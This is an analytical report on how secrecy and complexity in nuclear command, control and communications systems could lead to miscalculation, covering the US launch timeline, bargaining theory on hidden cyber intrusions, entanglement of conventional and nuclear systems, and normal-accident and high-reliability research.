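# Opacity in Military Command Systems and the Risk of Catastrophic Miscalculation

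## What nuclear command systems do, and who cannot see into them

A nuclear command system consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Specialists call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and outsiders know little about how most of their command systems work. This is partly because governments hide the systems from their rivals, and partly because some of the systems have grown so complicated that even the people who run them cannot fully predict how they will behave. Does this secrecy or complexity make a state more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake, or to lose control of its own weapons? Would more openness help, or would it make an attack more tempting?

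The United States is the best-documented case. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides the country's NC3 into command posts, sensors, communication links, and the missiles, submarines and bombers. Together these contain more than 250 components, including some ordinary phone lines. The armed services added each part to meet the problems of its decade, without an overall design. The oldest layer was a chain of Arctic radar stations, conceived in 1955 to spot Soviet bombers. Radars that could detect missiles followed in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s, and the last big overhaul came in the 1980s.

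### One warning, from detection to launch

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, lays out what would happen if Russia fired missiles at the United States, counting the minutes from launch.

Within about a minute of a launch, infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket plumes. The data go to warning teams at three main places: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By minute four the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report their confidence that the threat is real. If their confidence is medium or high, officers open an emergency conference by phone or video and bring in the president and whichever advisers they can reach. At about minute nine the head of STRATCOM spends roughly a minute briefing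 the president on the threat and the possible responses.

Ground radars do not detect the missiles until between minutes ten and fifteen. The delay matters because the American safeguard against false warnings, "dual phenomenology", depends on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as radar and infrared (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). On Blair's timeline, the president is already weighing a reply when the second source reports. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) points out that a president under that pressure might not wait for the second report.

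Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree. Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The president chooses, usually from a book of prepared plans, and reads out a code from a card that insiders call the biscuit. The card only proves that the speaker is the president and does not unlock any weapons. The Pentagon command center then turns the decision into an emergency action message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons.

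Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire. Knight-Boyle notes that the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused. The missiles leave their silos from about minute 22, a few minutes before the first Russian warheads land, and cannot be recalled.

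*U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists lasting control over the forces that survive an attack as a function of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Air Force therefore keeps a flying command post ready to take off within minutes and moves the aircraft between randomly chosen bases.

Launch on warning means firing on the evidence of sensors, before any warhead has landed. American officials often prefer the term "launch under attack". Winnefeld (2019), a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains that the United States built this capability so that it could respond before an attack destroyed most of its nuclear forces, their command system and the president. He thinks an option to respond later would be safer for everyone. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that the president would have less than ten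 minutes to decide. Critics fear that a false alarm could start a war in that time. Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

### Always and never

A nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that, in the words of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, they "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". Specialists call the conflict between these two demands the always/never dilemma.

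The Pentagon quantifies both demands. Under normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime; in a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. STRATCOM also requires the armed services to test how likely crews are to receive a valid message and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The one-in-a-billion limit concerns stray electricity and faulty parts, and does not cover the chance that a president gives a valid order for a bad reason.

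The two demands conflict because most things that make a launch easier during an attack also make it easier at any other time. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives two examples. Letting lower commanders decide speeds retaliation but leaves fewer people to prevent an unwanted launch. Keeping every step under the leaders' control lowers that risk, but an enemy who kills them or cuts their communications may prevent any retaliation.

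Engineers and planners therefore have to decide what the force does when it loses contact with the leadership. It can fail safe, meaning the weapons stay inert, or fail deadly, meaning whoever holds them can still use them. The best-known device for preventing unauthorized use is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a weapon, but it only delays someone determined to get past it. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, the political scientist Narang (2019) argues that every state hands over the ability to fire at some point, and that states differ mainly in when. The United States did it in peacetime during the Cold War, Pakistan would probably do it early in a crisis, and China seems to wait until very late in a war. These are informed guesses. Outsiders infer most of them from a country's broader nuclear strategy, because the command arrangements are secret.

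Predelegation is the practice of authorizing subordinate commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in late 1959, and the public first saw documentary evidence of them in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). If the Soviet Union attacked major US forces in Europe or launched missiles at American territory, and nobody could reach the president, the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among those who could respond with nuclear weapons. (The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, in response to the same fear.) Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, locate the weakness in the commander's position: anyone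 who holds everything needed to issue a legitimate order could also make an illegitimate one look genuine to everyone further down the chain. They also add civilian control to the other two demands on a command system, and predelegation strains it as well. It is not publicly known whether any American predelegation survives today.

### Why a rival cares

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Counterforce is an attack on a rival's nuclear weapons or on the command system that directs them. A state could keep all its warheads and still be unable to retaliate because no order reaches the crews. Arceneaux criticises much of the literature on nuclear strategy for treating a secure second strike as easy to obtain, even though weaknesses in command make it much less certain.

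Attacking a command system is also risky for the attacker. Jones (2019) writes in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that such an attack could limit the damage from a coming strike but could also provoke unexpected actions from nuclear forces that remain intact. A fail-deadly force would be the obvious worry.

Strategic stability means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any situation where states can get through a crisis without nuclear use. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it focuses on what each side believes would happen if it waited.

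### Concealment and inscrutability

States conceal their NC3 because an adversary who had mapped it could, as Narang puts it, make the entire nuclear force potentially useless in a war. This secrecy is aimed at rivals, but it usually keeps some of a state's own officials uninformed too. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of the officials in the American line of succession would be ready to manage a nuclear war, given how secret and complex the planning is. Someone who became president during an attack could know less about the system than a well-informed enemy does.

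Inscrutability comes from complexity and can arise even when nobody is hiding anything. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems and that no existing model or simulation can capture how the whole enterprise would behave in a real crisis. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, still wants exercises and wargames but does not think they are enough. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, record a related warning from a Stanford workshop of fifty specialists that a catastrophic accident can happen even when no component has failed.

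An operator in a nuclear command system may understand one console thoroughly without knowing how its output combines with everything else. A leader sees a summary at the end of a long chain, perhaps without knowing which sensors or programs shaped it. A rival cannot learn how the whole system works by spying, because the system's owner does not know either.

So a government can end concealment by deciding to talk, but it cannot end inscrutability that way. Still, the two reinforce each other. Hayes and colleagues complain that the people who run these systems share far too little about past failures, even with one another. Secrecy is an understandable part of the reason, but an organisation that classifies its mistakes has fewer chances to learn how its own systems behave.

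### What there is to disclose

Transparency means providing accurate information about forces, command procedures or intentions, or allowing a rival to observe them. People often argue about it as if it were a single dial. In practice a state can be open about one thing and silent about the next:

- **Numbers.** Anyone can look up that the US Navy has fourteen Ohio-class missile submarines.
- **Locations.** Where those submarines are on patrol is a secret, and their survival depends on it. Missile silos, by contrast, stay put and are visible from space.
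- **Launch procedures.** US law obliges the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified description of the president's guidance on using nuclear weapons. The guidance itself remains classified.
- **Safeguards.** The Pentagon publishes its accident limits, along with the rule that at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. It is hard to see how an attacker would profit from knowing either.
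- **Vulnerabilities.** Congress also requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack. A detailed list of the weak points would be a gift to an enemy.

The boundaries are not strict. Predelegation, for example, is a launch procedure, but a rival who knows that it exists has less reason to think that killing the president would prevent retaliation. If the rival also knows which commanders hold the authority, and under what conditions, it knows whom to attack first. Feaver and Geers argue more generally that revealing some information helps deterrence, but revealing too much helps the enemy work out how to defeat the system.

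### Ways for it to go wrong

Miscalculation is a deliberate decision to use force based on a false belief. The belief may be about the rival, a supposed attack, or one's own system, as when a president wrongly thinks that the missiles will be lost unless they are launched immediately. In a technical accident, a weapon launches or detonates because of poor design, a fault or mishandling, without anyone deciding to use it. In unauthorised use, the people who hold the weapons fire them on purpose without permission from the political leadership.

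Loss of control is broader. It covers any use of force that the legitimate leadership did not order or could not stop, so it takes in accidents and unauthorised use, but also an odder case. Imagine a commander with predelegated authority who has lost contact with a president who is alive and trying to negotiate a ceasefire. The commander follows the instructions to the letter and fires. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has disobeyed, yet the president could not prevent it. (In Pentagon documents "loss of control" often means something narrower, that the military no longer has secure custody of a weapon.)

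Locks and codes protect better against accidental and unauthorised use than against miscalculation. Knight-Boyle considers the American safeguards against the first two strong, and the chance of a launch without a presidential order extremely low. The safeguards do not stop a launch ordered through miscalculation, because the order is real and the codes match. Some cases fall in between. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Blair gives no date or further details, but the crews receiving the order would have struggled to tell it from a lawful command.

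### Where conventional command comes in

This report focuses mostly on nuclear systems because the stakes are highest there and the literature is largest. It also covers conventional command systems where they overlap with nuclear ones. Some American communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and some warning radars also serve missile defence, so an enemy trying only to win a conventional battle could also damage nuclear command. Some missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and early-warning sensors cannot detect which is on board. Shanahan adds that ordinary military sensors, networks and intelligence software help produce the information leaders would use to make a nuclear decision, possibly without the leaders knowing it.

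### Three positions

Some writers argue that secrecy between rivals is itself a cause of war by mistake. A government that cannot see what the other side has, or how its command system works, will assume the worst and may act on that assumption in a crisis.

Others see the danger as coming from within the state. They argue that command systems have become too complex for their own operators and leaders to predict, so a state could misread an attack or lose control of its weapons even if its rival hid nothing.

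Defenders of secrecy think transparency can weaken deterrence, because a rival who knows where the weapons are and how orders reach them can plan to destroy the weapons and the communication links. In their view, uncertainty gives the rival a reason to hold back.

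## The case that secrecy between rivals causes miscalculation

If a secret might lead rival governments into a war that neither wants, they could in principle use their embassies, hotlines and summits to tell each other what they need to know. Anyone who blames secrecy for war has to explain why they don't. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the usual explanation, which applies even to perfectly rational leaders who dislike fighting.

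### Missing a deal that both sides want

Fearon starts from the fact that war is expensive. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces and save the cost. Suppose two people must split $100, but each can refuse to share and pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average (half of $100, minus the $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

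The general version needs only a little algebra. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, so A will refuse any smaller share. It is worth 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so B will let A have at most *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides prefer any share between those two numbers to war, and because war always costs something, there is always a gap between them. (Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize, if necessary by adding money or concessions on other issues.)

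The two sides can still fail to reach the deal if they disagree about *p*. Fearon doesn't think this is enough to explain a war, since both would gain by sharing what they know. He argues that the bargaining itself prevents this, because a weak state can get a better deal by pretending to be strong, so its rivals discount whatever it says about its strength or determination. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russians meant it, but they would have said much the same if they had been bluffing. A state can make a warning more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this can also bring war closer.

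A strong state may have the opposite problem, because showing its strength would help the enemy prepare. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and conceded little in the negotiations. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how far their own army had improved. Announcing this would not have helped, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win would have been more convincing, but it might have ruined the plan.

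Fearon says only that hidden capabilities plausibly explain some disagreements about relative power. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Private information makes war possible, but predicting whether it will break out in a particular case is like predicting a coin toss.

### A hidden advantage in numbers

Now suppose that A and B would each lose 0.1 by fighting, and that B thinks they are evenly matched. B expects to get 0.4 from a war (0.5 minus the 0.1 loss), so it will concede at most 0.6 to A.

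But A has secretly disabled the links that carry orders to B's forces, and would actually win with probability 0.8. Fighting is worth 0.7 to A, so A demands at least 0.7. B will concede at most 0.6, so they reach no deal. If B knew about the disabled links, it would value fighting at only 0.1 and would concede up to 0.9. Both sides would then prefer any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9 to war.

A keeps its advantage secret because it has little to gain by telling B. If A only hints at the advantage, B can dismiss the hint as a bluff. If A proves it, B learns which links are broken and repairs them. The odds then return to even, and A can get no more than 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 it expects from fighting. Signing a deal before the repair would not help much either, since B could fix the links and then demand new terms.

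In this model, secrecy prevents a deal only when it makes the two estimates of A's chances differ by more than the combined costs of war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2, so there is no deal.

A cost of 0.1 is far too low for a nuclear war, and a realistic cost changes how the bargaining fails. Suppose war would cost each side as much as the whole prize. B would rather give up everything than fight, so a disagreement about the odds can no longer rule out a deal. But B assumes that A is just as frightened, so it sees no need to give up anything. A has cut B's forces off from their orders, so it expects little retaliation and is much less frightened than B thinks. B waits for A to back down, and A attacks. B has misjudged A's strength and its willingness to fight, and Fearon traces both mistakes to private information.

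### Weapons to show and weapons to hide

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, apply this logic to the hacking of NC3 systems. They note that most weapons become less useful once the enemy knows about them, but an enemy who knows all about a nuclear missile still cannot reliably stop it. Nuclear states can therefore advertise their weapons. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés, and both superpowers let satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace, because both sides had roughly the same idea of what a war would do to them.

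Hacking, by contrast, relies on flaws that the defender has not noticed, and a defender who learns of them can usually fix them. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that makes a cyber threat detailed enough to be believed will therefore probably lose the weapon, whereas it can threaten an enemy with a missile and still have the missile.

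An intruder in an NC3 network might blind the warning sensors, block real orders or insert false ones. If the break-in stays secret, the target goes on relying on a deterrent that may no longer work. In a crisis, the intruder knows it doesn't have to back down, and the target wrongly believes that it doesn't have to either. An ally under the target's nuclear protection might also take risks it would avoid if it knew the protection had failed.

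Earlier writers on attacks against NC3 worried mostly about attacks that the target notices, since a government that sees its command system failing might launch while it still can. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a hidden attack "much more insidious". A government that knows about the damage can at least take it into account. They sort the possible results of a crisis by whether anyone has really broken in and by what the target notices:

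| What the target notices | No real break-in | Real break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| A break-in it cannot repair | The rival can bluff it into conceding, or it launches early | The rival can force it to concede, or it launches early |
| A break-in it repairs | Suspicion and hostility grow | Suspicion and hostility grow |

They think an undetected break-in is most likely when a state with excellent hackers faces one with a small arsenal and weak defences, such as the United States and North Korea. American planners would want hidden access to North Korea's command system because it might save American cities if deterrence failed. But that access also makes deterrence more likely to fail, since North Korea would take more risks than it would if it knew its system was compromised. Planners may be tempted to attack early. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional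 Intermingling on State Decision-making* points out that limited or reversible attacks on command systems are attractive at the start of a crisis, partly because other countries don't see them.

This argument is theoretical, and no known crisis has unfolded this way. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation and judges this one the most dangerous. Most of the others depend on panic or error, but a hidden advantage can lead even clear-headed leaders into war. Lindsay also stresses that breaking into a well-defended NC3 system undetected is extremely hard, and that all 21 scenarios are very unlikely. Gartzke and Lindsay themselves expect hacking to raise a minuscule risk only slightly.

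They also simplify the starting point by assuming that rivals would agree about the nuclear balance if nobody hacked anything, which they call an "admittedly strong" assumption. States have always hidden their missile submarines, and mobile missiles are hard to count. During the Cold War, the superpowers did share a rough idea of how terrible a war would be, and that may be all the argument needs.

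*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Soper, 2017) models the idea mathematically and gets more reassuring results. Two states play a game of chicken in which they have a nuclear war if both stand firm, and each would rather back down than have that war. Soper adds a chance that each side's hackers will stop the other's missiles before launch. If only one side's hackers are good enough to make standing firm its best choice whatever the other does, the other side backs down and there is no nuclear exchange. If both sides' hackers are that good, both stand firm, but so many launches fail that an exchange is less likely than in the original game when both sides choose at random. If neither side's hackers are that good and both sides choose at random, the risk is the same as in the original game, because both stand firm more often by just enough to offset the failed launches.

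These results don't really answer Gartzke and Lindsay, because the players know how good each other's hackers are, and an advantage that everyone knows about can end in a concession. Soper goes on to outline a version with hidden capabilities. The model also counts an exchange only if both sides' weapons get through. If one side's attack fails and the other's succeeds, Soper scores the result as though the victim had backed down, even though it has suffered a nuclear attack.

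### CANOPY WING

As historical evidence that a government would secretly plan to disable a rival's nuclear command system, Gartzke and Lindsay cite CANOPY WING, reportedly a secret American programme from the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a source inside NATO. The documents described using microscopic carbon fibres to short-circuit communications and weapons systems, jamming Soviet communications just before an attack to make a counterattack impossible, and using computer-simulated voices to give false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

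Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the programme was meant to support a first strike. Jamming alone would have achieved little, because the Soviets would eventually have restored contact with their forces and expected an attack. The Americans would also have had only one good chance to use these methods, so they had a strong reason to keep them secret until then.

The sourcing is thin, since both this paper and Lindsay's later one rely on a single 2014 article by Benjamin Fischer, which draws on what Warsaw Pact officials learned through espionage. Gartzke and Lindsay admit that the details "remain sketchy", though they find them consistent with other American plans to attack Soviet nuclear forces. If the account is accurate, it shows that American planners were interested in such an attack, but not that the methods worked or that anyone used them. It is also an awkward example of a hidden threat,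 because the Warsaw Pact found out about it. In one Warsaw Pact account, the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines", which sounds more like fear than overconfidence.

### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

A war could also damage a nuclear command system without anyone intending it, because some of the system's equipment serves conventional forces too. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. The term also covers nuclear systems that conventional weapons can threaten, and weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

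*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) describes a hypothetical war between Russia and NATO. Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American missile defences shoot many of them down with help from the US early-warning system. Russia attacks that system to get its missiles through. Officials in Washington could mistake the attack for preparation for a limited nuclear strike on the United States.

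Moscow could announce that its aims were purely conventional, but it would say so even if they were not. This is Fearon's problem again, with intentions as the private information. The scenario does not require exotic weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017) judges that Russia could already carry out selective non-nuclear strikes on warning radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska.

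American leaders might feel pressure to escalate even if they understood the attack correctly. American nuclear strategy includes limiting the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting others in flight. This requires sensors that can find mobile missiles and guide American defences. If China began destroying those sensors during a conventional war, American leaders might fear they would soon lose any chance of limiting the damage.

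The same thing could happen in reverse. The United States might attack Russia's warning radars to protect American satellites, because those radars also track objects in space. Russia could take this as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. American forces could also hit nuclear weapons by mistake. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, note that China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. They add that a country whose submarines are being hunted may be unable to tell whether the hunters are targeting the ones with nuclear missiles.

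Acton thinks the victim would probably first make threats, disperse its mobile missiles or attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside enemy territory, rather than use nuclear weapons. The other side could misread these steps too.

Secrecy seems to explain only part of this ambiguity. The United States openly says that its warning satellites and radars support both nuclear and conventional operations, but an attack on them would still be ambiguous. China and Russia say less about their systems, so an American planner may not know that a particular radar matters to their nuclear forces. More openness about equipment could help an attacker avoid the most dangerous targets, but it would not reveal the attacker's purpose. Acton's main remedy is therefore modest. He wants each government to make its own officials aware that an attack on these systems may not have the purpose it appears to have.

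New weapons could make the overlap worse. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton notes that warning satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders. If the United States deployed conventionally armed gliders, Russian satellites that may previously have watched only for nuclear attack would become useful in a conventional war, and therefore worth attacking. China also appeared to be considering a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack. If it adopted that policy, losing its warning sensors in a conventional war would be much more alarming.

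Some analysts think the danger is exaggerated. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* (2021) observes that countries have attacked weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads without causing a nuclear war. It suggests that entanglement may even deter attacks because leaders consider them too risky. That record is reasonable evidence about missiles and aircraft, but much weaker evidence about warning satellites, whose loss could affect a country's view of an entire nuclear attack. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that entanglement increases the potential for inadvertent escalation, but treats its overall effect on stability as still debated. Schneider thinks the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that exploit leaders' trust in their data.

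### Planning for the worst

When military planners cannot see what a rival is doing, assuming the worst seems prudent, because underestimating a threat could leave their country without a deterrent. The rival's planners can reason the same way, and each side then takes the other's precautions as evidence that its fears were justified.

Hacking makes this worse because spying and sabotage start the same way. An intruder may only want to learn how a command system works. Lindsay suggests the intruder might even be checking that a rival has a reliable deterrent, which would usually be good for stability. But the target cannot tell whether the code it has found will later damage something. Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. The target also knows that a successful attack on its command system would take the attacker few resources, so it "assumes the worst".

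Acton and his co-authors describe how such a miscalculation could happen with missiles. China and Russia worry that American conventional weapons could destroy much of their nuclear arsenals and that missile defences could intercept what was left. In a crisis they might disperse their mobile missiles to protect them, and Russia might put its bombers on alert. American officials might mistake these moves for preparations for a nuclear attack. Some historians think Soviet officials made a similar mistake about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise.

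Acton and colleagues add that officials in China and Russia do not generally regard accidental escalation as a serious risk, and that this view makes such escalation more likely. Someone who doesn't believe in accidents will look for a hostile purpose behind every ambiguous event. Disclosing harmless facts might remove some fears. Alvira (2023), in *Nuclear Secrecy*, argues that responsible disclosure can dispel rumours and exaggerations among potential adversaries, though most of the article is about civil nuclear programmes.

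Worst-case planning is hard to reconcile with Gartzke and Lindsay's account of a hidden attack, in which the target is too confident because it doesn't know that its deterrent has failed. A government that always assumed the worst would suspect a break-in even when there was none, and might behave more cautiously in a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that nuclear states will worry about being hacked and that the worry may make them more careful, but they expect states that have been hacked to underestimate the damage. This seems plausible, since a government can fear hackers in general and still know very little about which of its links are broken. Still, secrecy cannot make the same government both too confident and too fearful about the same link, and the two errors need different remedies.

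### What happens when the weakness comes out

If secrecy causes the danger, revealing the truth should reduce it, and in the numerical example it does. Once B knows it has only a 20 percent chance of winning, it will concede up to 0.9 and a deal becomes possible. Gartzke and Lindsay think a government that discovers a serious weakness in its command system might well compromise. Lindsay adds that rushing to launch is "not strictly a rational move", because the country is already losing and would invite further retaliation. But a government that gives way may repair its systems and enter the next crisis angrier and more determined.

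It might also attack at once. Its leaders may think they are about to lose whatever forces they can still command, especially if they have found only part of the damage. The rival has a reason to hurry too, since it will lose its advantage once the repairs are finished.

Fearon's model shows how two rational and fully informed states can end up in this position. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first but only 0.35 if B did, and that war again costs each side 0.1. A can expect 0.55 from attacking first, so it won't accept less. B can expect the same, so it won't leave A more than 0.45. Any peaceful division therefore gives at least one side a reason to attack first, even though neither is hiding anything. This happens whenever the advantage of striking first is greater than the combined costs of war.

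Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often that large. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, they did not reason this way. He thinks the advantage is more likely to shrink the range of possible deals, so that a smaller misunderstanding is enough to cause a war. A nuclear war would be so destructive that striking first would be worthwhile only if it prevented most of the retaliation. An attacker could hope to achieve this if a first strike could disable the enemy's command system, and disclosing that weakness doesn't remove the danger until somebody repairs the system. Gartzke and Lindsay leave open whether leaders who discover such a weakness would compromise or attack, a question that researchers have begun to study with wargames.

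## The case that complexity hides a command system from its own operators

A weakness that comes from a command system's complexity may be unknown to anyone, whereas hackers who secretly disable a system know that it is broken. A president could order a launch because of a warning that the system produced in a way nobody had foreseen. Since the 1980s, social scientists have argued about whether good management can prevent this kind of failure, and both sides have drawn much of their evidence from the American military.

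### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things went wrong there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the faults produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half the core melted, and the rest could have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was happening.

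Perrow thinks two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first, interactive complexity, means that the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in either stage can affect the other. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The second property, tight coupling, means that the steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

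A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because people can understand a failure even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can postpone a decision or find a substitute for an absent teacher. Nuclear power plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow puts weapon systems in the same class.

In a system with both properties, Perrow argues, small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He calls such an accident "normal" because it is unavoidable, though it may be very rare. He doesn't count Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents, because he blames them on large and avoidable mistakes. Even a serious failure usually needs bad luck to become a catastrophe. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed at least 4,000 people, and the US government later counted 17 American leaks in 20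 years that could have been as deadly under other conditions.

The theory also implies that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs central control and local freedom to act, but Perrow doubts that an organisation can have both. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to consult and only the people at the top can see the overall picture. People on the spot need freedom to act because they are the ones who can make sense of the strange combinations of small faults that arise in a complex system. In the American launch procedure, the president decides alone, many steps away from the technicians who might recognise an odd reading.

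### What Sagan found in the nuclear arsenal

Political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to *Limits of safety*, an abstract of the research, he uncovered several previously unknown near-accidents. Sagan restates the findings in a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* and explains why the United States is a hard test for a pessimist. Its armed forces are highly professional and under firm civilian control, so any problems they have are likely to be worse elsewhere.

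Perrow had written mostly about the structure of technology, and Sagan added the politics inside organisations. People in a large organisation want different things, such as safety, higher output, a bigger department or a promotion, and Sagan uses these differences to explain why the usual safety measures often work less well than expected.

Backup devices, for example, make a system more complicated and harder to see into, and they can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats both the original device and its backup. Organisations may add them anyway, to be seen to act after an accident or because a department wants the budget. Organisations also struggle to learn from mistakes, because leaders would rather blame a junior operator than change a procedure. Blaming the operator clears the leaders and usually costs less. Operators know this, so they have good reason to keep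 quiet. Even a strong safety culture can backfire if it makes people protect the organisation's reputation and dismiss its critics.

The early-warning base at Thule in Greenland is Sagan's best example of a dangerous backup. Its radars watched for Soviet missiles, but if the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers, lost contact with the base, it would not know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a communication link had failed. NORAD therefore installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. SAC also wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 circling above the base, part of a bomber force that flew with thermonuclear weapons on board.

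According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters imagined that the bomber assigned to confirm an attack might crash and its weapons detonate. The explosion would have looked exactly like that attack. A B-52 on this mission did crash near Thule in January 1968, though without a nuclear explosion. Civilian officials then ended the routine flights with armed bombers, but SAC kept planning to send them over Thule in future crises.

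In another case, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody seems to have considered that Soviet intelligence might learn about the warheads and then see a missile leave the same base. Nothing had malfunctioned, and each decision made some sense by itself.

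These cases show that people who ran the system had overlooked dangerous interactions. They are weaker evidence about how likely a disaster was, since none led to a nuclear explosion. That outcome could mean that the safeguards worked or that the country was lucky. Sagan leans towards luck but gives the military some credit. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the nuclear forces performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

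### The reply from the aircraft carriers

Other researchers have studied organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. They think, in Sagan's summary, that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their recommendations, which include leaders who put safety first, plenty of backups, constant training, close study of near misses, and freedom for the people nearest a problem to deal with it.

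For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent long periods at sea watching crews land aircraft on American carriers. Before each landing, separate teams must adjust four machines that control the cables that stop the plane. If the setting is for too heavy a plane, the cable can tear off the plane's hook, and if it is for too light a plane, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the communication network for anything unusual. By April 1987 the crew of the USS Enterprise had made about a million settings, with no recorded error that cost an aircraft. For the whole fleet, the researchers estimated about one serious uncorrected error per million settings.

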